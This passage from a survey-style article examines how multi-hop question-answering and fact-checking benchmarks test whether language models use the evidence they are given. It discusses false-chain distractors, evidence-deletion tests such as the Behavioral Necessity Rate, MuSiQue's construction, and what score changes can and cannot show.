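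F1 fell for every model. With four false paragraphs, GPT-3.5's F1 fell 45%, from 78.5 to 43.1. Llama-2-13B's fell 47%, from 41.7 to 22.2, on questions in which the program had changed a name. GPT-4's F1, which Bhuiya and colleagues measured on only 250 examples, fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two false paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. Changing the prompt helped only a little. When Llama-2-13B took the most common of several sampled answers, its loss shrank from 19.4 points to 16.2.

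Bhuiya and colleagues compared three arrangements of false paragraphs to test whether the link between them matters. In the first, the paragraphs form a chain. In the second, they come from different altered questions, so they don't connect. In the third, they all come from second sub-questions, so each offers a rival answer but none leads to another. The table gives the fall in F1 in rounded points and includes Longformer, an older kind of model that the researchers trained on HotpotQA.

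| Model | Linked false paragraphs | Unlinked false paragraphs | Rival answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Mixtral | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama-2-70B | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24 | 25 | 16 |
| Longformer | 18 | 23 | 24 |

Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that language models tend to ignore misleading word matches but follow misleading chains. The results for Llama and Mixtral fit this, because their scores fell more when the distractor paragraphs formed a chain than when they were unlinked. GPT-3.5's scores fell about as much with unlinked paragraphs. Longformer's fell more with unlinked ones, which suggests that it relied more on matching words.

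But the link explains only part of the drop. Unlinked paragraphs lowered Mixtral's score by 17 points, and linking them lowered it by about 4 more. Even without a false chain, Mixtral had to distinguish the real answer from fluent paragraphs about a similar subject. Each arrangement also used a different group of questions, and the models' original scores vary between groups, so small differences between the columns may have other causes. Testing linked and unlinked paragraphs on the same questions would give a cleaner comparison.

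In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave 300 of the questions, each with two linked false paragraphs, to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The three models answered between 86.7% and 88.3% of them correctly. On a separate sample of ordinary HotpotQA questions, they got between 80.7% and 82.3% right. Because the samples differ, the higher scores don't mean that false chains help, but there is no sign that these chains still do much harm.

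Other false chains may still be harder. The three models correctly answered only about 64% of a sample from FalseCoTQA, a dataset with false chains built from factual knowledge. Without scores on the same questions with the false chains removed, it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the chains.

### False chains at every hop, with invented facts

A false chain can't mislead a model that gives an answer it memorized in training, so *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) also replaces the facts.

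The method starts from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each combine two to four simpler ones. A language model turns the real evidence into a chain of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It replaces every object with an invented one, keeps the names in the question, and rewrites the evidence to match. For a question with *n* hops, it then creates *n* false chains. The first departs from the correct chain at the first hop, the second at the second hop, and so on. For the question about Warrier, the method might give the following chains.

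| Chain | First hop | Second hop | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real facts | Warrier was a software engineer at Tata Consultancy Services | its headquarters are in Mumbai | Mumbai |
| Invented facts | Warrier was a software engineer at Norvane Systems | its headquarters are in Eldport | Eldport (now correct) |
| False chain from the first hop | Warrier invested in Halden Labs | it held its first conference in Corvane | Corvane |
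| False chain from the second hop | Warrier was a software engineer at Norvane Systems | it opened a branch office in Tarlow | Tarlow |

The input contains the rewritten evidence and a paragraph for each false hop, but not the original facts. The chain that leads to Tarlow is correct until its last step, so finding the right employer isn't enough. The fake answers are also the same type as the correct one, so a model can't succeed by looking for the only city in the text.

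The number of distractors grows quickly with the number of hops. A chain that departs at hop *j* has *n* − *j* + 1 false hops. If none of them repeats, the total is

*n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

Two-hop questions come with 3 false paragraphs, three-hop questions with 6 and four-hop questions with 10. GPT-4o's exact match fell from 43.84% on two-hop questions to 31.85% on four-hop ones, but the four-hop questions also have more distractors, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of longer reasoning alone.

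#### Whether the facts or the distractors do more harm

Yun and colleagues tested two models on the real evidence alone, then on the invented evidence, and finally on the invented evidence with distractors.

| Input | Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact match | Qwen2.5-7B, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Real evidence | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Invented evidence | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Invented evidence and distractors | 47.74 | 19.30 |
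| Question only | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Inventing the facts lowered both models' scores more than adding distractors that formed false chains did. Gemini's score fell by 8.2 points with the invented facts and by a further 3.1 with the distractors. For Qwen, the drops were 10.2 and 5.5 points.

However, the paper gives two final scores for Gemini on the same test, 47.74% in the comparison table and 44.27% in the main results. A third table breaks Gemini's results down by number of hops, with 44.89% for two, 45.13% for three and 40.74% for four. An overall score can't be higher than the best of these, so the breakdown fits 44.27% but not 47.74%. If the other figures in the comparison are right, the distractors lowered Gemini's score by about 6.6 points rather than 3.1. The invented facts still lowered it more, but the gap is much smaller.

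The loss from invented facts can have several causes. With real evidence, a model may answer some questions from memory, and invented facts remove that help. A model may also read the invented evidence correctly but give the answer it remembers, despite instructions to use only the context. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes that left some questions without a clear answer. Yun and colleagues describe the construction as fully automated and report no human check of the rewritten texts. They acknowledge that the language model's style could give models an unintended cue.

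*CofCA*, an earlier dataset with rewritten facts, showed a similar gap. GPT-4's exact match was 69.9% on datasets based on Wikipedia and 53.1% on CofCA. The questions also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the new facts alone, but it is consistent with memory raising scores on familiar material. Testing false chains with real facts can therefore understate how easily they mislead a model, though using invented facts can understate how well the model would do on real ones.

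### Name-sharing chains as training data

Competing chains are also used for training. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) uses them to teach language models to collect evidence from long texts and discard what turns out to be misleading. Its hard distractors include partial chains that share names, relations or answer types with the real evidence but lead to a wrong conclusion. A language model writes these passages, and the researchers remove any that contain the right answer or make the question ambiguous.

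The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and learns from rewards. The model keeps a list of evidence. It can add an item, drop one, explain how two items fit together, or give its answer. A second model, which doesn't change during training, measures how useful the list is by estimating how predictable it makes the right answer. If ℓ(*E*) is the second model's prediction error on the right answer, given the question and a list of evidence *E*, the value of the list is essentially

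V(*E*) = (ℓ(∅) − ℓ(*E*)) / ℓ(∅)

where ∅ is an empty list. The reward for dropping an item is the value after the change minus the value before it, within fixed limits.

Suppose the model has added both the sentence about Warrier's job at Tata Consultancy Services and the one about Blue Lotus Audio. The prediction error for "Mumbai" is 2.0 with an empty list, 1.2 with both sentences and 0.8 with only the Tata Consultancy Services sentence. Dropping the Blue Lotus Audio sentence raises the value from 0.4 to 0.6 and earns a reward of 0.2. Dropping the Tata Consultancy Services sentence instead would probably lower the value and earn a negative reward. Rejecting a name earns a reward only if it improves the remaining evidence.

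Gao and Marttinen trained three language models in this way. On LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long texts, the models scored 3.2 to 4.0 points higher than with the best alternative training method. The alternative methods used the same training data, including the distractors, so the gains come from the rewards and don't measure what the name-sharing chains contributed.

In a separate test of 150 examples, the models also kept fewer distractors in their final lists than they did with the alternative methods. One model kept more when the researchers trained it without the reward for dropping items. But the researchers built the test examples the same way as the training data, so the models may have learned to recognise this kind of distractor. To find out whether the chains themselves help, researchers could train one model with name-sharing chains and another with only random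 distractors, then test both on chains from a different source.

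## Whether a correct answer depends on its evidence

Tests with distractors measure whether added text misleads a model, but a model can pass them without using the evidence. If it remembers from training that Sachin Warrier's employer has its headquarters in Mumbai, it can give that answer no matter what false chain appears in the input. To find out whether a correct answer depends on the evidence, researchers use a deletion test, in which they remove a piece of evidence and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

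### Sufficient and necessary evidence

Evidence is sufficient if it settles a question or claim by itself. A piece of evidence is necessary if the remaining text is not enough to settle the question or claim.

Tao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of necessity. A piece of evidence is conceptually necessary if, once it is deleted, nothing left in the input leads to the right answer. This depends only on the text. Behavioural necessity also depends on the model, which must answer correctly with the full text and incorrectly after the deletion. For example, the sentence about Warrier's job is conceptually necessary if nothing else in the input connects him to Tata Consultancy Services. Even then, it is not behaviourally necessary for a model that picks the only headquarters in the text, because that model still answers correctly without the sentence.

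### Answering without joining the facts

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) studies disconnected reasoning (DiRe), in which a model uses several facts but never connects them. In one example, the question is which country gained independence when the Cold War started. A model should find the year the Cold War started, 1947, and then find a country that became independent that year. But if India is the only country in the text with a date of independence, a model can answer "India" without using the year the Cold War started.

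Their test has four steps:

1. Divide the evidence into two groups. Here, one group is the fact about the Cold War and the other is the fact about India.
2. Give the model the full text without the first group, and separately the full text without the second.
3. Combine the two outputs by a simple rule. For answers, keep the one in which the model has more confidence. For evidence selection, pool the facts it selected in the two runs.
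4. Score the combined output as if it came from a single run.

The model never has both facts at once, so it can't have used one to find the other. It may still answer "India" with high confidence when the Cold War fact is missing, and give some other answer with less confidence when the India fact is missing. The rule then keeps "India", and the test counts the question as answerable by disconnected reasoning.

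Evidence with *n* facts can be divided into two parts in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways (one for two facts, seven for four). The test uses the division on which the model does best, because a model can skip any link. Longer questions have more divisions, so they also have more chances to count as answerable by luck.

Trivedi and colleagues estimate how much of a model's ordinary score could come from disconnected reasoning by taking the lower of its two scores on each question, one with the full text and one from the test. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. It could have earned about 54 of those points without joining the facts, which leaves 17.5. A much simpler and older model had about as many points left, so most of XLNet's improvement over it could have come from better disconnected reasoning.

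As a check, the researchers tested a version of XLNet that processes one paragraph at a time and so can't join facts from different paragraphs. As expected, its score on the test was almost the same as its ordinary score. The 17.5 points are still only an estimate for the full model, which may join facts when it has both and guess when it doesn't. The test also penalises a model that correctly combines the fact about India with a Cold War start date it learned in training.

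Selecting the right evidence doesn't show that a model combines it either. When the researchers trained XLNet on the divided inputs, its pooled selections reached an F1 of 91.2 for evidence paragraphs. The evidence scores on PolitiHop could have the same weakness, since a model may find each sentence in an evidence set separately.

### Making models recognise missing evidence

Trivedi and colleagues also deleted evidence to make HotpotQA harder to answer by disconnected reasoning. Each question comes in three versions, one with both supporting facts and two that each lack one of them. The model has to recognise which version has sufficient evidence, and it gets no credit for the question if it misjudges any of the three. All versions have the same number of paragraphs, so the model can't identify the sufficient one by its length.

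With the three versions, an XLNet model trained on divided inputs reached an answer F1 of 40.7 through disconnected reasoning, down from 59.8. The three versions also worked better than AddDoc, which adds altered copies of the answer document. On a joint score for answers and evidence sentences, disconnected reasoning reached 47 with AddDoc, 36 with the three versions and 33 with both.

Deleting an evidence paragraph makes a question unanswerable only if no other paragraph supplies the missing information. The researchers had people check one randomly chosen non-evidence paragraph for each of 115 questions, and only two of these paragraphs could replace a deleted fact.

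### How MuSiQue discourages shortcuts

The same group later built a dataset in which skipping a hop should fail from the start. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, composed about 25,000 questions from simpler ones:

1. Collect questions that need one paragraph each, and find pairs in which the answer to one is a name in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" contains that name.
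2. Discard a pair if a trained model can answer the first question without any text, or the second with the linking name hidden. "Who succeeded [hidden]?" is too easy if the text mentions only one successor.
3. Join the remaining pairs into chains of two to four hops, and have people write each chain as one natural question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"
4. Add distractors until there are 20 paragraphs. These come from paragraphs that serve as evidence for other questions, so a model can't recognise evidence by its general style.
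5. Give each question an unanswerable twin by removing every paragraph that contains the answer to one of its hops.

The filter in step 2 makes skipping hops less likely to produce a correct answer. Suppose a model answers each simple question correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent. It then gets all three hops of a question right about 51% of the time (0.8³). If it can answer the last hop without the other two 60% of the time, it will be correct more often by skipping them. The filter is meant to bring that 60% below 51%.

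The table gives answer F1 for models that can't join the evidence. 2WikiMultiHopQA is another dataset of questions about Wikipedia, composed by fixed rules.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model trained and tested on divided evidence | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

Without the filter, the one-paragraph model would have scored 59.2 on MuSiQue, so the filter accounts for much of the difference. But shortcuts remain, since the model in the second row scored less than ten points below a model of the same design that had all the evidence at once (47.3).

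Pairing each question with an unanswerable twin makes the test stricter. A model gets credit only if it identifies which twin is answerable and answers it. On this test, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3.

### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

MuSiQue's filter relied on models from around 2020, and later models know far more facts. Tao and colleagues therefore tested whether current models need the evidence in MuSiQue and similar datasets. Their measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), is the share of deletions that turn a correct answer into a wrong one:

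BNR = (1 / |*I*⁺|) × Σᵢ (1 / |*H*ᵢ|) × Σₕ (1 − *D*ᵢₕ)

The first sum covers *I*⁺, the set of questions that the model answers correctly with the full text. *H*ᵢ is the set of evidence pieces for question *i*, usually one per hop. *D*ᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question *i* correctly without piece *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers both of these invented questions correctly with the full text.

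| Question | Deleted evidence | Still correct? | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which river runs through the composer Lena Orsk's birthplace? | Orsk was born in Tarnby | yes | 1 |
| | The Velde runs through Tarnby | no | 0 |
| When did the firm that employed the architect of Dunmore Hall close? | Ida Crane designed Dunmore Hall | no | 0 |
| | Crane worked for Holt & Sons | no | 0 |
| | Holt & Sons closed in 1931 | no | 0 |

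One of the two deletions for the river question changes the model's answer, as do all three for the firm question. The BNR is (1/2 + 3/3) / 2 = 75%. Pooling the five deletions would give 80%, because the firm question has more deletions and would count for more. Questions that the model gets wrong with the full text don't count, so a model can't raise its BNR by answering every question wrong.

Deleting evidence could also change an answer because it shortens or disrupts the input. As a control, Tao and colleagues delete a similar amount of background text. For MuSiQue, the two deletions differ in length by at most five tokens or 5%, whichever is larger. If accuracy falls only when the evidence is deleted, the drop is due to the missing evidence rather than to deletion in general.

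### What current models need

The audit covered 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of four other sets. These four include HotpotQA questions with false chains that GPT-4 wrote (the plausible distractors). In every set with false chains, the chains stayed in the input throughout. The table gives average percentages across DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

| Questions | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, background deleted | Accuracy, one piece of evidence deleted |
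|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

Correct answers stayed correct after nearly three in four deletions of evidence on MuSiQue, and after about five in six on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Deleting background text made almost no difference, so the failures were mostly due to the missing evidence.

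The plausible distractors show why the two kinds of test can disagree. The false chains did these models little apparent harm when the evidence was complete, yet the BNR was almost three times as high as on ordinary HotpotQA questions. This comparison is rough because the samples differ. A likely reason for the higher BNR is that a false chain offers a wrong answer when part of the real chain is missing. A model that could otherwise have guessed "Mumbai" because it was the only headquarters mentioned now also has "Chennai" to choose from.

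### Rebuilding questions so that each hop matters

*REALHOP* is also a method for rebuilding questions so that a model needs every hop. In one example, the model has to find out which museum displays a manuscript by Evan Hale's son.

Alan Reed in the original question is renamed Evan Hale, and the manuscript and the museum also have new names. A model can't have memorized the answer because these people and objects don't exist. The original passages stay in the input as background.

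For at least half of the hops, including the last, the method splits one fact between two or more statements. For example, one statement says that the manuscript *Winter Letters* is entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another says that entry E7 is on display at Harbor Museum. Neither statement is meant to be enough on its own.

Each hop gets at least one false path that leads all the way to a different answer. For example, if the question is which museum displays the book by Evan's son, a false path could be that Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. To choose the right museum, a model has to distinguish the son from the nephew.

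The competing paths are either strict or flexible. A strict path differs from the question only at the chosen hop. For example, Evan's son might have translated another manuscript instead of writing it, and a different museum might display that manuscript. A flexible path can also differ at a later hop, and automated checks may leave only fragments of it.

Language models write the new text, and separate checks look for missing facts, ambiguous references and unintended correct answers. The researchers didn't use the deletion test results to choose which questions to keep. People checked a sample of 100 rebuilt MuSiQue questions and accepted 98.

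On the 790 rebuilt questions, average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly. The two BNRs cover partly different questions, because a model may answer the original correctly but not the rebuilt version. When Tao and colleagues compared only questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, BNR rose by about the same amount, between 66.6 and 69.7 points.

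The false paths also account for most of the errors made with the full text. Between 64.3% and 69.5% of the wrong answers exactly matched the end of a planned false path.

The method gave similar results on two other sources. On 81 questions from FRAMES, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, BNR rose from 6.6–8.1% to about 89%. On 216 questions about long documents, BNR was above 96%, but the three models answered only 27% to 41% of these questions correctly, so each model's BNR is based on roughly 60 to 90 questions. Scores on the long questions also varied widely across 16 models, from 26.1% for Kimi K2.6 to 82.6% for Claude Opus 5.

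### Which changes make the difference

Tao and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 73 MuSiQue questions. The "gold-only" condition has the new names and split relations but no competing paths. The next two conditions each add one kind of competing path, and the "full" condition has both. The six earlier models include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

| | Original | Gold-only | With flexible paths | With strict paths | Full |
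|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, six earlier models | 65.5 | 58.8 | 34.2 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| Mean accuracy, three current models | 94.9 | 93.0 | 89.8 | 87.9 | 82.8 |
| Mean BNR, three current models | 23.3 | 57.9 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 91.3 |

The current models' accuracy fell by only 1.9 points from the original questions to gold-only, but their BNR more than doubled. Accuracy alone would barely have shown that the models depended much more on the text. Part of the increase in BNR probably comes from removing remembered answers, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new names from that of the split relations.

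Adding either kind of competing path raised BNR by nearly 30 more points. The paths were much harder for the earlier models, whose accuracy fell by 39 points from gold-only to full, compared with 10 for the current models. The earlier models have no BNR because they answered too few of the full questions correctly.

### Other reasons for an answer to survive or fail

A model that gives the same answer after evidence is deleted may be relying on memory, which is not always a fault. A model that knows Warrier's employer from training can still reason in two steps by combining that knowledge with the sentence about the headquarters. A low BNR therefore shows that the model can answer without the supplied evidence, but not how it reaches the answer.

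An answer can also fail for reasons other than missing evidence. On the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, 7% to 10% of correct answers became wrong when only background text was missing, compared with about 94% when evidence was missing. Most BNR scores come from one run with the full text and one per deletion, so they include some random variation.

Deleting a piece of real evidence may leave a competing false path as the only complete one. If the model then answers wrongly, its answer reflects the remaining text as well as how it used the full text. In the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, deletion removes a whole paragraph, which may also remove part of a false path.

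A high BNR doesn't show that a model joined the facts, either. The BERT model from PolitiHop, for instance, only adds up separate sentence scores. In the earlier example with three sentences, the probability of "false" was 0.71. If the most important sentence is removed and the other two weights grow from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, the probability of "false" falls to 0.425. If the rest of the probability belongs to "half-true", the verdict changes. The deletion test would then count the removed sentence as necessary, even though the model never compared it with another.

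The rebuilt questions are also synthetic. They place invented people and planned chains in existing documents, whereas the evidence for real questions is often partial, repeated or conflicting. A model that depends on every hop of an invented chain may still rely on memory when it checks a claim about a well-known politician.

### Deletion in fact checking

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed whole sentences or optional phrases, such as dates and adverbs, from the evidence for claims in FEVER, HOVER and VitaminC (a dataset based on Wikipedia edits). They then asked people whether the remaining evidence was still sufficient. One claim is that *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967. The evidence says that the band is Pink Floyd and that it was founded in 1965. Without the sentence about the founding, the album's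 title and the band's name aren't enough to settle the claim.

The models detected that evidence was missing in 63% of cases when the deleted phrase was part of a date, but in only 21% when it was an adverbial modifier.

The researchers chose deletion over replacement because a new word could itself influence the verdict. The same objection applies to the entity-overlap set.

### A deletion test for PolitiHop

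A PolitiHop claim can have several evidence sets, each sufficient for the verdict. *REALHOP*'s measure would give misleading results for such claims. If two of the sets have no sentence in common, deleting any one sentence leaves at least one set intact, so a careful reader would still reach the same verdict and have a BNR of zero.

The test therefore has to distinguish deletions that leave a complete set of evidence from those that don't. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses a similar rule, which treats evidence as sufficient if it contains one complete annotated set. The table applies this rule to the claim about 20 million converts, using the same two hypothetical sets as before.

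| Deleted sentences | Date argument | Immunity argument | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | whole | whole | false |
| the three about dates | gone | whole | false |
| the two about immunity and Iran | whole | gone | false |
| all five | gone | gone | not enough evidence |
| five non-evidence sentences of similar length | whole | whole | false |

This gives two scores for claims that the model first gets right. The first is how often the model keeps its verdict when at least one evidence set is complete, which should be near 100%. The second is how often it abandons the verdict when no set is complete, which should also be high. A model that repeats PolitiFact's rating from memory would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

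Deleting one sentence from each evidence set is enough to break every set, provided each set needs the sentence it loses. Deleting a sentence that two sets both need breaks both. The published averages don't show how often sets share sentences. Ostrowski and colleagues report 4.08 sets per test article and 2.88 sentences per set, and the product matches their figure of 11.75 evidence sentences per article. Either the sets never overlap or the figure counts shared sentences more than once. The second is more likely, because two annotators working on the same article will often choose some of the same sentences.

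An annotated set may also contain more than a reader needs. The sentence that dates the outbreak in Wuhan also states that both posts appeared before it, so deleting the sentence that dates the Facebook post would leave the conclusion in the text. Even if all five sentences were deleted, Newsweek's report on the danger to Muslim prisoners would still count against immunity. People would have to judge whether the remaining text is sufficient, as they did for Atanasova and colleagues.

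#### Verdicts when the evidence is gone

PolitiHop has no label for claims with too little evidence, so a model has to choose "false", "half-true" or "true" even after every evidence set has been deleted. Suppose a model uses the evidence to get all 200 test claims right, and answers "false" whenever the evidence is missing. With every set deleted, its answers would stay the same on the 149 false claims and change on the other 51. It would appear to depend on the evidence for only 25.5% of claims, although it used the evidence for all of them.

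One remedy is to measure probabilities instead of verdicts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, used this approach to find evidence in HotpotQA without annotations. For a sentence or group of sentences *s*, the effect of deletion is

Δ*P*(*s*) = *P*(answer | full text) − *P*(answer | text without *s*)

Combining the effect of removing sentences with the effect of adding them back identified sentences that included 87% of the annotated evidence. On PolitiHop, a fall in the probability of "false" from 0.95 to 0.55 would count as dependence on the evidence even though the verdict stayed the same. Deleting a whole set of sentences at once matters here too, because removing one may have little effect if another supports the same verdict.

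Another remedy is to restore the missing label and train the model to use it, but how well this works depends on the training examples. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a model on scientific claims, with a fixed placeholder in place of missing evidence. In testing, the model recognised every placeholder, but when it received related sentences that didn't settle the claim, it recognised none of 54 cases that people had confirmed as insufficient. It mostly answered that the evidence supported the claim. Training with unrelated sentences raised the share it recognised to only 21.6%, while training with sentences that shared many words with the claim raised it to 69.1%.

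A PolitiHop model trained on empty articles could likewise learn to detect empty articles. Incomplete evidence sets would make better training examples, as long as people first checked that the remaining sentences didn't settle the claim.

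## What a fall in score, or none, allows one to conclude

Ostrowski and colleagues concluded that Transformer-XH is robust to shared names because it scored similarly on the even split and the entity-overlap set. That conclusion depends on premises that the scores alone can't establish. So does the opposite conclusion, that a model whose score falls must have relied on names.

### The argument behind the test

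Written out in full, the argument has seven steps:

1. The distractors carry the cue (a shared name) as strongly as the evidence sentences do.
2. The distractors are not evidence.
3. The swap changes nothing else that affects the score.
4. A model that relied on the cue would therefore score lower after the swap.
5. This model does not score lower.
6. So this model does not rely on the cue.
7. So this model reasons from the evidence.

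The claim of robustness is step 6. Ostrowski and colleagues also describe the set as a good test of whether a model can reason over evidence, which would extend the argument to step 7.

Step 1 often fails because an evidence sentence may contain several of the names and a distractor only one. The test then barely interferes with the use of names, so a model that uses them can still pass.

Step 2 fails when a distractor happens to be evidence, which makes a model that selects it look worse than it is.

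Step 3 fails because the swap also changes the topic and removes context. If these changes help the model about as much as they hurt it, the score stays level even though the task has changed a good deal.

Step 4 also requires a score that falls when the distractors harm the model's reasoning. Most PolitiHop claims are false, so a model can stop using the evidence and still get about three in four verdicts right by always answering "false".

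The lack of a significant difference is not enough for step 5. Suppose 30 of 200 verdicts change, 15 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well, extends about 5 points either way. If verdicts changed at the same rate, a study would need about 1,440 claims to narrow that range to 2 points either way.

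### How a model that uses names can pass

Even if the first five steps hold for a particular score, step 6 doesn't follow when a model uses several cues. In the earlier example, the article on the supposed converts has five evidence sentences and five others. Before the swap, all ten are on the same topic and eight share a name with the evidence. After the swap, all ten share a name with the evidence, but only the five evidence sentences are on the topic.

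Three simple programs each select six sentences. The first gives a sentence a point for a shared name, the second gives a point for the right topic, and the third gives a point for each. All three break ties at random.

| Cue the program uses | Evidence precision before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared names | 63% | 50% |
| Topic | 50% | 83% |
| Shared names and topic | 63% | 83% |

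The program that uses both cues relies on names before the swap, since without them its precision would be 50% instead of 63%. Its score still rises by 20 points after the swap, because the topic then separates evidence from distractors. A researcher who saw only that rise would wrongly conclude that the program does not use names.

The program that uses only the topic shows why step 7 fails too. It doesn't rely on names and passes the test easily, but it never works out how two sentences bear on the claim. Real models can also use other cues, including the speaker, the claim's wording and the stock notice about Facebook.

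Some cues are also hard to find by checking one part of the input at a time. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence in a pair, so that the two words together determined the label but neither did alone. A model given only one sentence would do no better than chance, while a model given both could get every label right without understanding either.

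They found a less artificial case in an existing dataset. A model that received only the second sentence of each pair labelled 70.1% correctly. When it also received the last noun of the first sentence, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require both sentences. For example, the noun "camera" helped it label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, presumably because children who face a camera in the training data are usually smiling.

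### Why passing proves less than failing

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) discuss this problem in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set, the kind of test they propose, contains small variations on a test example, most of which change the right answer. In one example, an officer's career followed a normal path "once" NASA picked her as an astronaut. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. A model gets credit for consistency only if it answers every version correctly.

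Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having only negative predictive power. A wrong answer shows that the model departs from the correct rule near that example, but right answers can't confirm that it follows the rule, because nobody can write and label every possible variation. They add that adversarial tests and ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

The published entity-overlap set contains one choice of distractors per claim, so it leaves many other choices untested. If 500 sentences share a name with the evidence for a claim, there are about 255 billion ways to choose five of them.

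The entity-overlap set also can't detect a model that predicts the verdict from the claim's wording alone, because the swap changes no verdicts. Contrast sets avoid this weakness because the right answer changes along with the text. Symmetric PolitiHop is closer to a contrast set.

Bhuiya and colleagues make the same point about multi-hop questions. They argue that when a model's score doesn't fall on a test like AddDoc, the test may be unsuited to that model. AddDoc was designed to mislead models that match words, and a language model may take shortcuts that the test doesn't affect.

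The same asymmetry makes these tests useful, because one well-controlled set of failures is enough to refute the general claim that a model is robust to shared names. The entity-overlap set also takes little work to build, since a program can generate it from existing annotations. Contrast sets require experts, but Gardner and colleagues estimate that one person can produce around 1,000 examples in about a week.

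A failure can be evidence against a model's reasoning even if the distractors aren't typical of real articles. Bhuiya and colleagues argue that if people credit models with multi-hop reasoning, they should expect it in unusual cases as well as in most ordinary ones. That seems fair as long as a careful reader can still find the answer. An artificial test can then refute a claim about what a model can do, though it doesn't show how often the model will fail in use.

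### Other explanations for a fall

A fall refutes robustness to shared names only if the names caused it. Four other explanations are common:

- **Unfamiliar text.** A model trained on whole articles may do badly on a mixture of sentences from six articles, whatever names they contain.
- **Lost context.** The removed sentences may have supported the answer or explained what a pronoun referred to.
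- **Ambiguous items.** A distractor may support a second answer or contradict the evidence, so that the recorded answer is no longer the only reasonable one.
- **General sensitivity to added text.** Any extra material may lower the score, even if it has no connection with the question.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) presents NoisyBench, a collection of tests that helps with the last of these. It gives models the same questions with no distractors, with random documents, or with hard negatives, which look relevant but don't help answer the question. For MuSiQue, the hard negatives are the dataset's own distractors.

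| Model | MuSiQue, no distractors | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.3 points with random documents but 49.9 with hard negatives, so sensitivity to added text in general explains little of its fall with hard negatives. DeepSeek-R1 lost 11.0 points with random documents and 12.8 with hard negatives. Without the random condition, a researcher might have attributed all 12.8 points to misleading content, even though unrelated text lowered the score almost as much.

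The two conditions may differ in length as well as relevance. Lee and colleagues assigned 100 random documents to each question, whereas an input with MuSiQue's own distractors has only 20 paragraphs. In a separate experiment, they mixed several kinds of distractor while keeping the total length constant, and the mixtures did more harm than any single kind. So length can't be the whole explanation, but it may contribute to the scores in the table.

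The scoring also affects what a small fall means. A question counts as solved if at least one of several answers is right (eight answers, unless the original benchmark sets another number). Suppose distractors cut the chance that each answer is right from 90% to 40%, and the eight answers are independent. The chance that at least one is right falls only from nearly 100% to 98%, so a stable score can hide a large loss of reliability. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 37.4 is more striking under such lenient scoring, because for more than six in ten questions none of its answers was right.

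That result may not apply to newer models. Tao and colleagues tested three newer models, which averaged 87.4% on MuSiQue with the background paragraphs in place. Either models have improved greatly or something in NoisyBench's set-up made these distractors unusually harmful.

Hard negatives also share several things with the question at once, including topic, wording and often names. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) used questions that need two documents, which may be in different languages. Between the two documents they placed distractors that were either on a topic similar to the first document's or from unrelated examples. Both kinds lowered the score of Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, but those on a similar topic lowered it more.

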